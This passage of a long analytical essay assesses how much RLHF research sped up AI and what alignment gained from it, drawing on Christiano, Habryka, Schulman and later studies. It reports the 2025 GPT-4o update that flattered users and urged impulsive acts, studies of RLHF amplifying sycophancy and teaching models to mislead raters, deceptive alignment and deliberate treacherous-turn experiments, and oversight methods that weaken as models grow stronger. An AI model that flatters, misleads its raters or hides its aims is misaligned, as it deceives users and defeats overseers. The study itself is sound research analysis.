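| Character.AI | September 2022 | Models made for conversation, details unpublished | Yes, free of charge | None known |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | RLHF, with written rules and web search | No | Close |

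FLAN shows that people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk had found a way to make base models follow instructions. Google researchers fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets, which they had rewritten as plain instructions, a method called *instruction tuning*. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests in which neither model saw worked examples. A month later BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, released T0, a smaller model trained in much the same way.

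But most of those datasets were academic exercises, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a paragraph, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by fine-tuning the full-size GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. They also rated both models slightly below OpenAI's supervised model, which was trained to imitate answers to the kind of request customers made. Instruction tuning as Google practised it would not have produced ChatGPT, but a company that noticed the mismatch could have fixed a good part of it by paying people to write better examples, without reinforcement learning.

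LaMDA came closer to RLHF than the phrase "supervised fine-tuning" suggests. Google had people rate its answers for qualities such as good sense, interest and safety, and trained LaMDA to predict those ratings. LaMDA then wrote several answers to each message, discarded any that it predicted people would call unsafe, and gave the best of the rest. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team built ChatGPT, described the general technique in an October 2022 interview with Robin Chauhan, saying that once researchers have a reward model, they can skip reinforcement learning and use the model to re-rank a batch of answers. Google therefore already had a learned predictor of human judgements and had only to train the chatbot against it. It would have had a reason to do so, since writing several answers for every one that a user sees is expensive for a popular product.

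Character.AI is the closest there is to a test of Christiano's view that a free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, left Google to found it and opened it to the public about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that people seemed impressed by it although it appeared to rely on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, but allowed that its base models might have had RLHF too. Unlike ChatGPT, Character.AI did not alarm Google or attract a million users in five days. Meta's BlenderBot, another free chatbot from the same summer, flopped, so a chat window that anybody could use was evidently not enough.

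It doesn't follow that RLHF supplied what was missing. Character.AI offered conversations with invented personalities. Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Google's chatbots were also good at chatting in character but couldn't help him rewrite his code. Before ChatGPT, nobody had offered a free, general-purpose assistant built on a model as strong as GPT-3.5, with or without RLHF.

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "decently close", but not by training it once on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly, because some are beyond its ability. Getting close would have taken several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers and the model learned from the corrections, which he said "looks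 a bit more like RL".

This is good evidence for Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, but Schulman's substitute replaces only the reward model and PPO. It still has people respond to what the model does. A world without RLHF in the narrow sense would probably have had something like ChatGPT. The result would have been worse if nobody had thought of training models on human reactions to their output, but that idea is so simple that it is hard to imagine a whole industry missing it for long.

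A slightly worse method could have produced a much less popular product, though, if ChatGPT was only just good enough to catch on. When Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked Schulman about ChatGPT's popularity, he mainly credited its ease of use, but added that it was perhaps "slightly above threshold" in how seldom it made things up. He told Patel that another OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, released shortly before ChatGPT, would also have come decently close in a chat window, though it was worse at recognizing its own limits.

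Schulman also said the chat format helped with training. OpenAI had asked its contractors to judge whether a model had continued a piece of text in a helpful way, a task that was confusing for both the contractors and the model. Everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so once the task was conversation, contractors gave more consistent guidance and the model developed a more coherent personality. Some of the improvement that people credit to RLHF may therefore have come from giving contractors a clearer task, which a team using supervised fine-tuning could have done just as well.

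### How late RLHF would have been

Habryka's best argument that the safety researchers made a difference is that no independent laboratory built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. His figure is closer to the 20 months between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

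The correction strengthens his argument, because it means competitors failed to act for an extra year. But they couldn't use the whole two and a half years. Most had no model of GPT-3's size until 2021, and OpenAI didn't publish the InstructGPT method until March 2022. A company that wanted to see the method work on real customers before copying it had less than nine months.

Sparrow is a counterexample to Habryka's claim as worded, since DeepMind trained it with RLHF and described it two months before ChatGPT came out. But its senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on language models and human feedback, and DeepMind's safety researchers had collaborated on the original 2017 experiments. Habryka had asked for examples of RLHF teams that did not descend from Christiano's, a standard that excludes both DeepMind and Anthropic.

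Christiano answered that his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that someone else would have done it once it was. On this view, no independent teams were working on it because nobody yet had much to gain. He thought that if the world had done without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody tried it.

By 2019, researchers outside OpenAI's safety team had already combined dialogue, human preferences, reinforcement learning and a penalty for drift. Natasha Jaques, whose penalty for drift OpenAI adopted, worked with co-authors on training chatbots by reinforcement learning from people's implicit preferences, meaning signs of approval in what they write rather than explicit ratings. They published this research a couple of months before OpenAI's first results with language models. The podcast TalkRL describes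 Jaques as a scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Her team's models were far smaller, and Google did not turn the idea into a product.

Christiano gave Schulman as an example of someone who would have developed RLHF anyway. He pointed out that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, turned to language models because GPT-3 was so impressive, and had similar tastes in research, so he "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka was unconvinced because he believed Schulman was himself motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this and said Schulman wanted to make useful things.

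Schulman's interviews mostly support Christiano's account of the motive. He told Chauhan that GPT-3 had blown him away and that he had then seen making language models useful as the next frontier. He said this six weeks before ChatGPT's release, so he had no controversy to defend himself against. He told Manke that an AI takeover was quite unlikely and that some of the arguments for worrying about present models were a little far-fetched. Someone with those views probably wouldn't have given up the research to keep AI unprofitable. He did say that the risk called for great care, and in August 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. The safety motive Habryka described was real, but it does not seem to have been the main one in 2020.

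The interviews support Habryka, because they show that Schulman learned RLHF from the alignment researchers he is supposed to have been able to replace. Schulman told Manke that the first work resembling what OpenAI was doing by then was the 2017 paper led by Christiano, and that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" when the safety team followed it with work on summarization. He also told Chauhan that his team's earlier project WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, used a method adapted from previous work on human preferences.

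Schulman might have worked out RLHF without the safety team. He had led the invention of PPO, the algorithm the team used, and he told Chauhan that any real-world use of reinforcement learning needs people to judge what the AI did. But Christiano's colleagues had spent about three years learning how to instruct raters, keep a model from exploiting its reward, and make these methods run on large language models. They spent part of that time waiting for better base models, which Schulman would have had from the start. A delay of one or two years seems more likely than a few weeks or a decade. A popular chatbot would have been delayed less, because repeated fine-tuning could have substituted for RLHF until somebody developed it.

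In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT, Meta released the chat version of Llama 2, for which it had collected more than a million human comparisons. This shows how quickly a company could copy the method, but not how soon one would have invented it, because Meta had OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers to follow and a rival's success to justify the cost.

*John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, a summary of a more recent interview, reports Schulman's view that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He mentioned nanoGPT, a small program, written by one person, that trains language models on a single machine. This example gives his claim only limited support, since people use nanoGPT to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far less capable than GPT-3.5.

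But if he is right that the means existed in 2018, that fits Habryka's outlook better than the idea that ChatGPT was bound to appear. Nobody used those means until 2022, so technical possibility was not enough, and the date depended on when somebody came to believe in the approach. The safety researchers were among the few who believed early that training language models on human judgements would prove useful.

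### If RLHF was inevitable, so were its benefits

A commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano rejected both arguments. He said the first would also imply that scaling up language models made no difference to when AGI arrives, since people would have done that for other reasons too. He answered the second by saying that most things, including LessWrong, have some harmful effects, which have to be weighed against the good ones.

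A simple model makes his answer easier to examine. Suppose that research brings an invention forward by $m$ months. In each of those months, having the method early is worth $b$ to alignment and does harm $c$ by speeding up AI. Let $d$ stand for any lasting difference that comes from who developed it and how. The net effect is then

$$m(b - c) + d$$

Calling RLHF inevitable means only that $m$ is limited. A smaller $m$ shrinks the benefit and the harm together, so it doesn't change which is larger. Christiano therefore can't use inevitability to dismiss the harm without also discounting the benefit, and the same applies to critics who would use it to dismiss the benefit.

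Christiano can argue that the benefits and harms of developing RLHF early come at different times. In an invented example, safety researchers bring RLHF forward by 30 months. For the first 20 months, few companies care about it, so each month brings 3 units of benefit and 1 of harm, for a net gain of 40. For the last 10 months, companies are building products with it, so the monthly harm rises to 6 while the benefit stays at 3, for a net loss of 30. The overall gain is 10. This is roughly Christiano's case for working on RLHF before it mattered commercially.

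Suppose that alignment researchers could do little with RLHF in the first 20 months, so that the benefit was only 0.5 a month. The early months then contribute −10, and the total falls to −40. Christiano's own account lends some support to this assumption. He said the argument against his work that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected debate and similar schemes to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was wrong by about a factor of a hundred. He said he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas better suited to small models.

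His phrase "sooner and in a different way" applies to the last term, $d$. Christiano wanted people to use a clean, flexible method whose reward they could change, rather than cruder fixes without that control. If the first successful method tends to become the standard one, that advantage could outlast the head start. The harm could last too. Habryka worried about how many companies had joined the race, and a company that enters because of an early chatbot stays in the race after the date when the chatbot would otherwise have appeared.

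Dividing up the credit does not settle the matter either, because counterfactual effects need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose ChatGPT's success is worth 100 and required a strong base model, training on feedback and a free website. Removing any one of them would lose the full 100, so the three effects add up to 300. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* applied this reasoning to Google's later spending on AI, which might have required both OpenAI's demonstration of RLHF and leaders at Google who were inclined to respond to it.

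When contributions can replace each other, their individual effects add up to less than their combined effect. Suppose ChatGPT needed either RLHF or repeated fine-tuning, but not both. Removing only one would have made no difference, while removing both would have prevented ChatGPT. Similarly, two researchers could each truthfully say that the other would have done the work, even though it would not have happened if both had refrained.

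This explains part of the disagreement about Schulman. Christiano asked what would have happened if he and his team had not worked on RLHF, and for that question Schulman counts as someone who could have done the work instead. Habryka asked what would have happened if people who cared about safety had agreed not to work on it, and Schulman might have been one of them. A researcher choosing a project has reason to ask Christiano's question, but Habryka's is better for a community deciding what to encourage.

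### GPT-3 and the larger charge

Christiano told Habryka that the big argument for a negative impact was safety-minded people helping to train large language models, "not the RLHF stuff". According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, several of the company's future founders worked out *scaling laws* in 2019, showing that AI models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The same group then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results.

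The safety-minded group contributed an early conviction that much larger models would be worth the money, but it did not invent the underlying technology. One of Christiano's critics claimed that both GPT and RLHF began as alignment strategies, then withdrew the claim about GPT after others corrected it. Google researchers working on language introduced the *transformer*, the design that GPT models use, and Alec Radford at OpenAI applied it to predicting text in work unconnected to alignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and already famous for his part in an earlier breakthrough in image recognition, was officially in charge of scaling these models.

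Other companies were also building larger models, but in smaller steps. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters when OpenAI announced it in February 2019, and a year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion, followed in May 2020. If the largest models had kept growing as fast as they did in the year before Microsoft's announcement, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around January 2021, about eight months later than OpenAI did. The real delay would probably have been longer, because each step cost far more than the one before and part of the growth was a response to GPT-2. Even eight months is much longer than the few days by which Christiano thinks he personally brought powerful AI closer.

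RLHF may also have been one of the reasons for building larger models. Amodei, who led the GPT-3 effort and now runs Anthropic, has said that the whole reason for scaling the models was that the earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. One of his co-founders recalled another motive, which was to help people take safety seriously by forecasting AI trends. Amodei was speaking years later, to colleagues at a company that depends on both RLHF and scaling, so he may have made the history neater than it was. If he is even partly right, Christiano cannot treat RLHF as a minor offence and GPT-3 as a separate, larger one.

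### A world without AI safety researchers

People who blame the safety community as a whole also point to its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In an online discussion in 2023, one participant estimated that the community had brought AGI about five years closer, and another put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3 percent. Others expected a smaller effect because video games would have kept graphics chips improving. Once the chips were cheap enough, they argued, some hobbyist or start-up would have tried a large model and noticed that it worked. One of them thought that even if safety-minded people had started the field ten years early, a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years after ours, because it would have had better hardware at every step.

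A fictional scenario published in 2025 imagines a world where nobody takes AGI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Large language models first appear in 2021 as a dull feature of cloud computing services, with names like "text-parrot", and companies use them for procurement and customer service. Vendors see no reason to pay for training on human preferences, so they leave customers to block offensive output with word lists. Models approach the level of GPT-3.5 only around 2025. Academics test RLHF on office work in 2026, and vendors sell the result as "variance control". Companies then discover scaling, on much better hardware. By 2028 AI progress has caught up with some of the fastest forecasts for the real world, while hardly anybody is working on safety.

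The author admits that a story is not evidence, and offers this one to challenge the assumption that a world without safety researchers would have had more time to prepare. But the story is hard to reconcile with how little RLHF required. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI needed about 40 contractors and less than two percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A company selling a customer-service model would have had good reason to commit those resources.

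One reader thought such a world would look much more like ours, and guessed that progress in 2025 would be only six months to a year behind. Philosophy students were already discussing thinking machines, films had long shown robots taking over, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had been predicting for years when computers would match people. The author replied that people too easily treat technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which was possible for decades but which companies neglected for lack of excitement and demand. Another reader suggested that makers of companion chatbots, such as Replika, would have scaled up language models because lonely users wanted smarter company and help with their homework.

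The late catch-up is the part of the story that matters most for the accusation, and it depends on some luck. Demand for AI has paid for much of the recent progress in chips, so a world where AI was ignored for longer should have had worse hardware when interest finally grew. In the story, this problem is solved when ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to other manufacturers during the pandemic. Without that deal, AI would still start late in the story but have no obvious way to catch up by 2028.

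## What alignment research gained from RLHF

Extra time before dangerous AI arrives is useful only if someone uses it to learn how to control such systems. Christiano defends RLHF mainly because it let alignment researchers start learning sooner. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that they could not get far with hard problems before they had solved the easy ones. Until someone had made RLHF work on language models, a warning that models might learn to fool their raters was speculation about a method nobody used, while the models had plenty of more ordinary faults. He also thinks that much of the earlier alignment research was needed only if learning from people proved too expensive, which it did not.

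### The flattering update to GPT-4o

By 2025, chatbots seldom responded to a request by listing more requests, and researchers were studying a subtler fault called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them rather than be truthful.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

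OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was training its models by then. OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on good answers written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's written rules, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

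None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

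Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on feedback has this effect. They started from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model has probability $p$ of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ the average over those that don't. Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

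$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If the starting model agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time, every agreeing answer scores just 0.1 higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $m_1$ is 2.7 times $m_0$ and the trained model agrees 40 percent of the time. If corrections score higher, training makes the model less sycophantic. A starting model that almost never agrees with the false belief will barely change.

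Shapira and his co-authors tested publicly available reward models to see which case is more common. They used questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from a model made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it came from.

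Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people may reward a model for agreeing with their mistakes. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but OpenAI changed too many things at once for the episode to test it.

The evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers 24 percentage points more often for the texts and 18 points more often for the programs. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and attributed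 much of the result to major bugs. It found no support for the original claim after correcting one of the experiments, but did not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

All this research supports Christiano's view that people learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it. A critic could answer that RLHF made sycophancy worse, so researchers were partly studying damage they had done. But if companies were going to train chatbots on human approval anyway, the early work mainly affected when researchers found the problem and how much they knew about it by then.

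### Later methods built from the same parts

Christiano's second argument is that more ambitious alignment schemes need the same machinery as RLHF. Researchers can replace the lone human rater with something better and keep most of the rest.

In *Constitutional AI*, introduced by Anthropic in December 2022, an AI compares some or all of the answers using a list of principles written by people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that AI feedback is easier to collect in bulk and may work on tasks that are too hard for human raters. Anthropic trains its Claude models with such a list, so Constitutional AI is the clearest case of RLHF leading to another alignment method that a large company uses.

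People still choose the principles and decide whether the results are good. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that human judgement, on which both RLHF and Constitutional AI ultimately depend, is "fast becoming the weak link" as AI systems produce longer and more complicated work. Errors people make under time pressure end up in the training.

Researchers have tried to strengthen that link by giving the judge an AI assistant, an approach they call *scalable oversight*. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, points out mistakes in computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results promising but mixed. CriticGPT found more mistakes than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, so it is unclear what the people contributed.

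Debate, which Irving and Christiano had in mind from the start, has also had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose an answer, a second copy of that model agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. They compared this with having the proposer defend its answer unopposed. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check.

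The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The gain came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference.

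Elasky and colleagues note a more worrying 2025 result from Engels and colleagues, who tested several oversight methods in games. Debate did best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer. Alignment researchers most need these methods for systems much stronger than their overseers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that, as of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols to train or supervise its products. Companies don't publish everything they do, and some researchers count Constitutional AI as one of these methods. Even so, Christiano had hoped for a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018, and in 2026 researchers were still finding out when a simple critique helps.

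That slow progress strengthens the objection Christiano found most compelling, which is that most of the follow-up work failed at GPT-3's scale and safety researchers could have waited. The early start probably led to Constitutional AI sooner, since Anthropic's founders brought their experience with RLHF from OpenAI. It helped much less with debate and amplification, which Christiano gave as the reason for starting early.

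Researchers also gained practical experience. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, though Yudkowsky himself has little experience of getting things to work. Some of those plans, Christiano says, are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He also fears that a community that avoided anything useful to AI companies might end up doing no engineering, and would then struggle to implement a solution if it found one. The early experiments taught researchers things that would have been hard to learn from theory, such as how readily raters reward copying. But the same practical knowledge also helped Schulman's team build ChatGPT.

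### Whether RLHF hides the problem

Pessimists think most of these benefits are not real. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that the method cannot work in the situation that matters most. It predicts unrestrained conflict between AI systems, in which people would be too slow to judge each action and could not tell whether a move against an enemy would also hurt bystanders. It adds that the winning side might not have used RLHF responsibly anyway.

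The essay's more serious charge is that RLHF makes things worse. RLHF speeds up AI, and by training models to do things that look good to people, it removes the visible faults that alignment researchers might have worked on. Because the resulting chatbots are pleasant, people also conclude that alignment is going well and lose interest in the harder problem.

One commenter questioned the picture of the future behind this argument. The world is already full of conflicts between parties that don't pursue victory at any cost, partly because others gang up on anyone who causes too much damage, and the commenter saw no reason why AI would soon end this restraint. Another doubted that Christiano had ever meant RLHF to give AI the right values, and thought the dispute might have little to do with RLHF and might disappear if both sides agreed about how AI becomes dangerous.

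Christiano accepts that RLHF can remove behaviour that looks bad and leave behaviour that only looks fine. But researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model with deliberately weak raters, then have stronger raters check what the weak ones missed, which produces realistic examples of the failure critics fear. He expects that without RLHF, companies would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes. He writes that the objection relies on an "unreasonably optimistic" idea of how often superficial problems lead people to find deep solutions.

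Both sides can cite the GPT-4o episode. As the critics would expect, the model learned to flatter users, who rewarded it, and OpenAI's tests missed the problem. But OpenAI noticed it within days of the release and reversed the update. Flattery is easy to spot once hundreds of millions of people are exposed to it. A model that behaved well only while waiting for a chance to misbehave would be much harder to catch, so the quick correction offers little reassurance about that risk.

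Some critics would have preferred to keep models closer to pure text prediction. They argue that a model that only predicts text has no goals of its own to protect, while RLHF gives it a reason to seek high ratings by whatever means work. Christiano agrees that a model imitating people won't deliberately do things people wouldn't do, whereas one pursuing reward might find creative and harmful ways to get it. But he thinks text predictors become dangerous in similar ways once someone pushes them to be as useful as RLHF models. He suspects the difference in risk is small and says only experiments can settle the question.

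### Why the difficulty of alignment matters more than the weeks

Christiano concedes that if training on human judgements is a dead end, that would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", because most of the benefits would not be real. He doesn't think anyone has shown that it is a dead end. Nearly all the arguments that it will fail apply to systems beyond human level, and he finds it unclear how far beyond. Many of these arguments rely on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. He thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but could never justify a probability of 90 percent rather than 50. He also expects researchers can improve RLHF a good deal.

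One can compare RLHF's benefit to alignment with its acceleration of AI by measuring both in weeks. Habryka's figures imply that RLHF shortened timelines by at least four to eight weeks, and Christiano's imply much less. Someone who believes RLHF advanced alignment as much as 20 weeks of ordinary research would have (an invented figure) will approve of it on either estimate, while someone who believes it contributed nothing will disapprove even if it shortened timelines by a single day. The choice of estimate matters only for people in between, who might put the benefit at three or four weeks.

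Those estimates also vary much less than opinions about the benefit. Some people think RLHF was a necessary step towards controlling AI, and others think it gave the world a false sense of security, which would make the benefit negative. These two groups could not resolve their disagreement by arguing for months about investment in 2023.

The two groups also disagree about what experiments can show. Christiano wants researchers to create small treacherous turns on purpose, by training a weak AI under an even weaker overseer until it behaves well for a long time and then overpowers the overseer. He thinks this would convince most machine-learning researchers that a stronger AI might do the same to a stronger overseer, and would let them test ways to prevent it. One commenter objected that researchers would learn little from such an experiment unless the weak system gained its abilities the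 same way a dangerous one would, and that building such a system would itself advance capabilities.

The evidence up to early 2026 was better than many pessimists would have predicted, though it didn't yet come from the kind of systems they feared. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models became more capable, they also became more aligned on several measures, even after people could no longer supervise them reliably. The author had worried that alignment would stall at that point "as RLHF runs out of steam", and partly credits its continued progress to models showing little sign of scheming or colluding, which let developers use some models to monitor others. But alignment was improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes, and if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

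### The overhang argument

Christiano also claims a benefit for RLHF that doesn't depend on any later alignment method. He argues that if nobody had made language models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer. Investment would have grown more slowly at first, then surged when people realised their mistake. He would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. At the lower price, more companies could afford to train one, and those that did could quickly scale it up.

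RLHF fits this argument well because it is so cheap that a company can close an overhang very suddenly, whenever it decides to try.

Whether a smoother path is worth an earlier arrival depends on when safety research does the most good. In an invented example, AI progresses steadily and becomes dangerous after ten years, and for the last four of them researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. In the alternative, a slow start delays dangerous AI until the eleventh year, but the rush to catch up leaves only two years with such systems. If a year of research on nearly dangerous systems is worth $k$ ordinary years, the totals are

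$$6 + 4k \quad \text{and} \quad 9 + 2k$$

The steady path is better if $k$ is more than 1.5. Christiano, who expects most useful safety work to come late, would put $k$ far higher. Someone who thinks the world most needs slow theoretical research, or time to negotiate treaties, might put it below 1.5 and prefer the delay.

The example depends on the industry making up most of the lost time, which is doubtful. Chip factories and data centres take years to build. With less demand for AI, companies would have built fewer of them, and so would have had less spare computing power to catch up quickly.

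Christiano's other views also limit the size of this benefit. He believes GPT-4 would soon have corrected the public's misperception anyway, in which case ChatGPT prevented only a few months' worth of overhang. He doesn't claim that the effect makes acceleration good, only that it probably cancels most of the benefit of slowing down. At most, then, the argument is a reason to lower estimates of the harm from RLHF.

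### ChatGPT as a public warning

ChatGPT also drew attention to the risks of AI, and Christiano thinks it plausible that getting this attention earlier did some good. A commenter on his post had expected public alarm to help bring about regulation, and governments did become more interested. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to study the risks. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since worked on ways to control untrustworthy AI agents.

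However, ChatGPT also attracted the money and the competitors, which Habryka expected to make regulation harder. It was an odd warning too, because it mostly showed people that AI was helpful and polite, partly because of RLHF. The chatbot that frightened people in early 2023 was Sydney, which may not have gone through OpenAI's RLHF process.

If GPT-4 would have alerted people anyway, RLHF deserves credit for only a few months of extra warning, and the value of those months depends on how governments used them. In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* called society's lack of preparation the worst news in AI safety and perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, though its author was not confident that governments would use a pause wisely.

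## Rules for judging safety research by its spillover

Since 2022, several people who worry about AI risk have proposed ways to decide in advance whether a piece of safety research is worth its spillover. RLHF is the example they argue about most.

### Leaving general capabilities alone

The strictest rule comes from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) starts from the idea that intelligence can help or harm safety. A smarter system makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage if its goals are bad or its user is malicious. If a technique makes a model both safer and smarter, its effect on total risk is therefore unclear, even if it greatly improves the safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the gain in intelligence a *capabilities externality*.

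They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves some aspect of safety and how much it improves ordinary indicators of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in Atari games. The method should at least shift the balance toward safety, and cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything the model has seen. Models that are better at recognising images are usually better at this too, so researchers can make "safety progress" simply by building a better image model. Hendrycks wants methods that improve anomaly detection while leaving image recognition about where it was.

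Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study certain dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build those models anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty to do in the meantime. Five months before ChatGPT's release, they listed training language models on users' preferences as safety work that advances capabilities, because "users prefer smarter models". They suggested instead teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

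Hendrycks does not count commercial value as a general capability. Customers prefer safe products, so almost any success in safety will help to sell AI, and even warning people about AI may attract investors. A rule against all such effects would forbid the whole field of safety research. He considers these effects very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

Christiano doubts that safety research can be separated from capabilities research in this way. He argues that companies avoid using AI in many products because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods, so research on robustness and honesty should also speed up adoption. Hendrycks replied that honesty means a model reports what it believes, while accuracy means its beliefs are correct, and that only accuracy makes a model smarter.

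Hendrycks's distinction is sound, but it fits his own complaint about RLHF badly. He blamed InstructGPT for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier and sending billions of dollars into AI. That harm came from the product's popularity, a kind of effect he leaves out as too small to matter. He could answer that RLHF still breaks the rule because his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. But the usual tests would then be a poor way to enforce the rule, since RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score.

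### Putting a price on lost time

Christiano prefers to add up the gains and losses. If $S$ is the progress a project makes on safety, $A$ is the time by which it brings dangerous AI closer, and $X$ is the cost of each unit of lost time, the project's value is

$$V = S - X \cdot A$$

He would prefer a project that produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of capabilities progress to one that produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress. By the formula, the first project is better as long as $X$ is below 9. Someone who followed the cautious version of Hendrycks's rule would choose the second.

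Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but he did not think researchers should choose projects by estimating it. Philosophers distinguish between what makes an action right and how people should decide what to do. A doctor may believe that only patients' welfare matters and still never lie to them, because doctors who decide case by case too easily find reasons to lie. Hendrycks thinks AI researchers are in a similar position, because money, competition and wishful thinking all push them toward building smarter models. Christiano answered that the usual reasons for following firm rules mostly don't apply here, and that he had not seen reasonable estimates that supported so much concern about spillover.

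Under the estimates from the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the verdict on RLHF depends heavily on $X$. Suppose again that RLHF advanced alignment as much as 20 weeks of ordinary research would have. If it sped up AI by eight weeks, as Habryka's figures allow, it was worthwhile only if $X$ is below 2.5. If it sped up AI by four weeks, the limit is 5. If the speedup was half a week, which is closer to Christiano's view, the limit is 40. Someone who sets $X$ at 3 would therefore approve of RLHF if the speedup was four weeks but not if it was eight.

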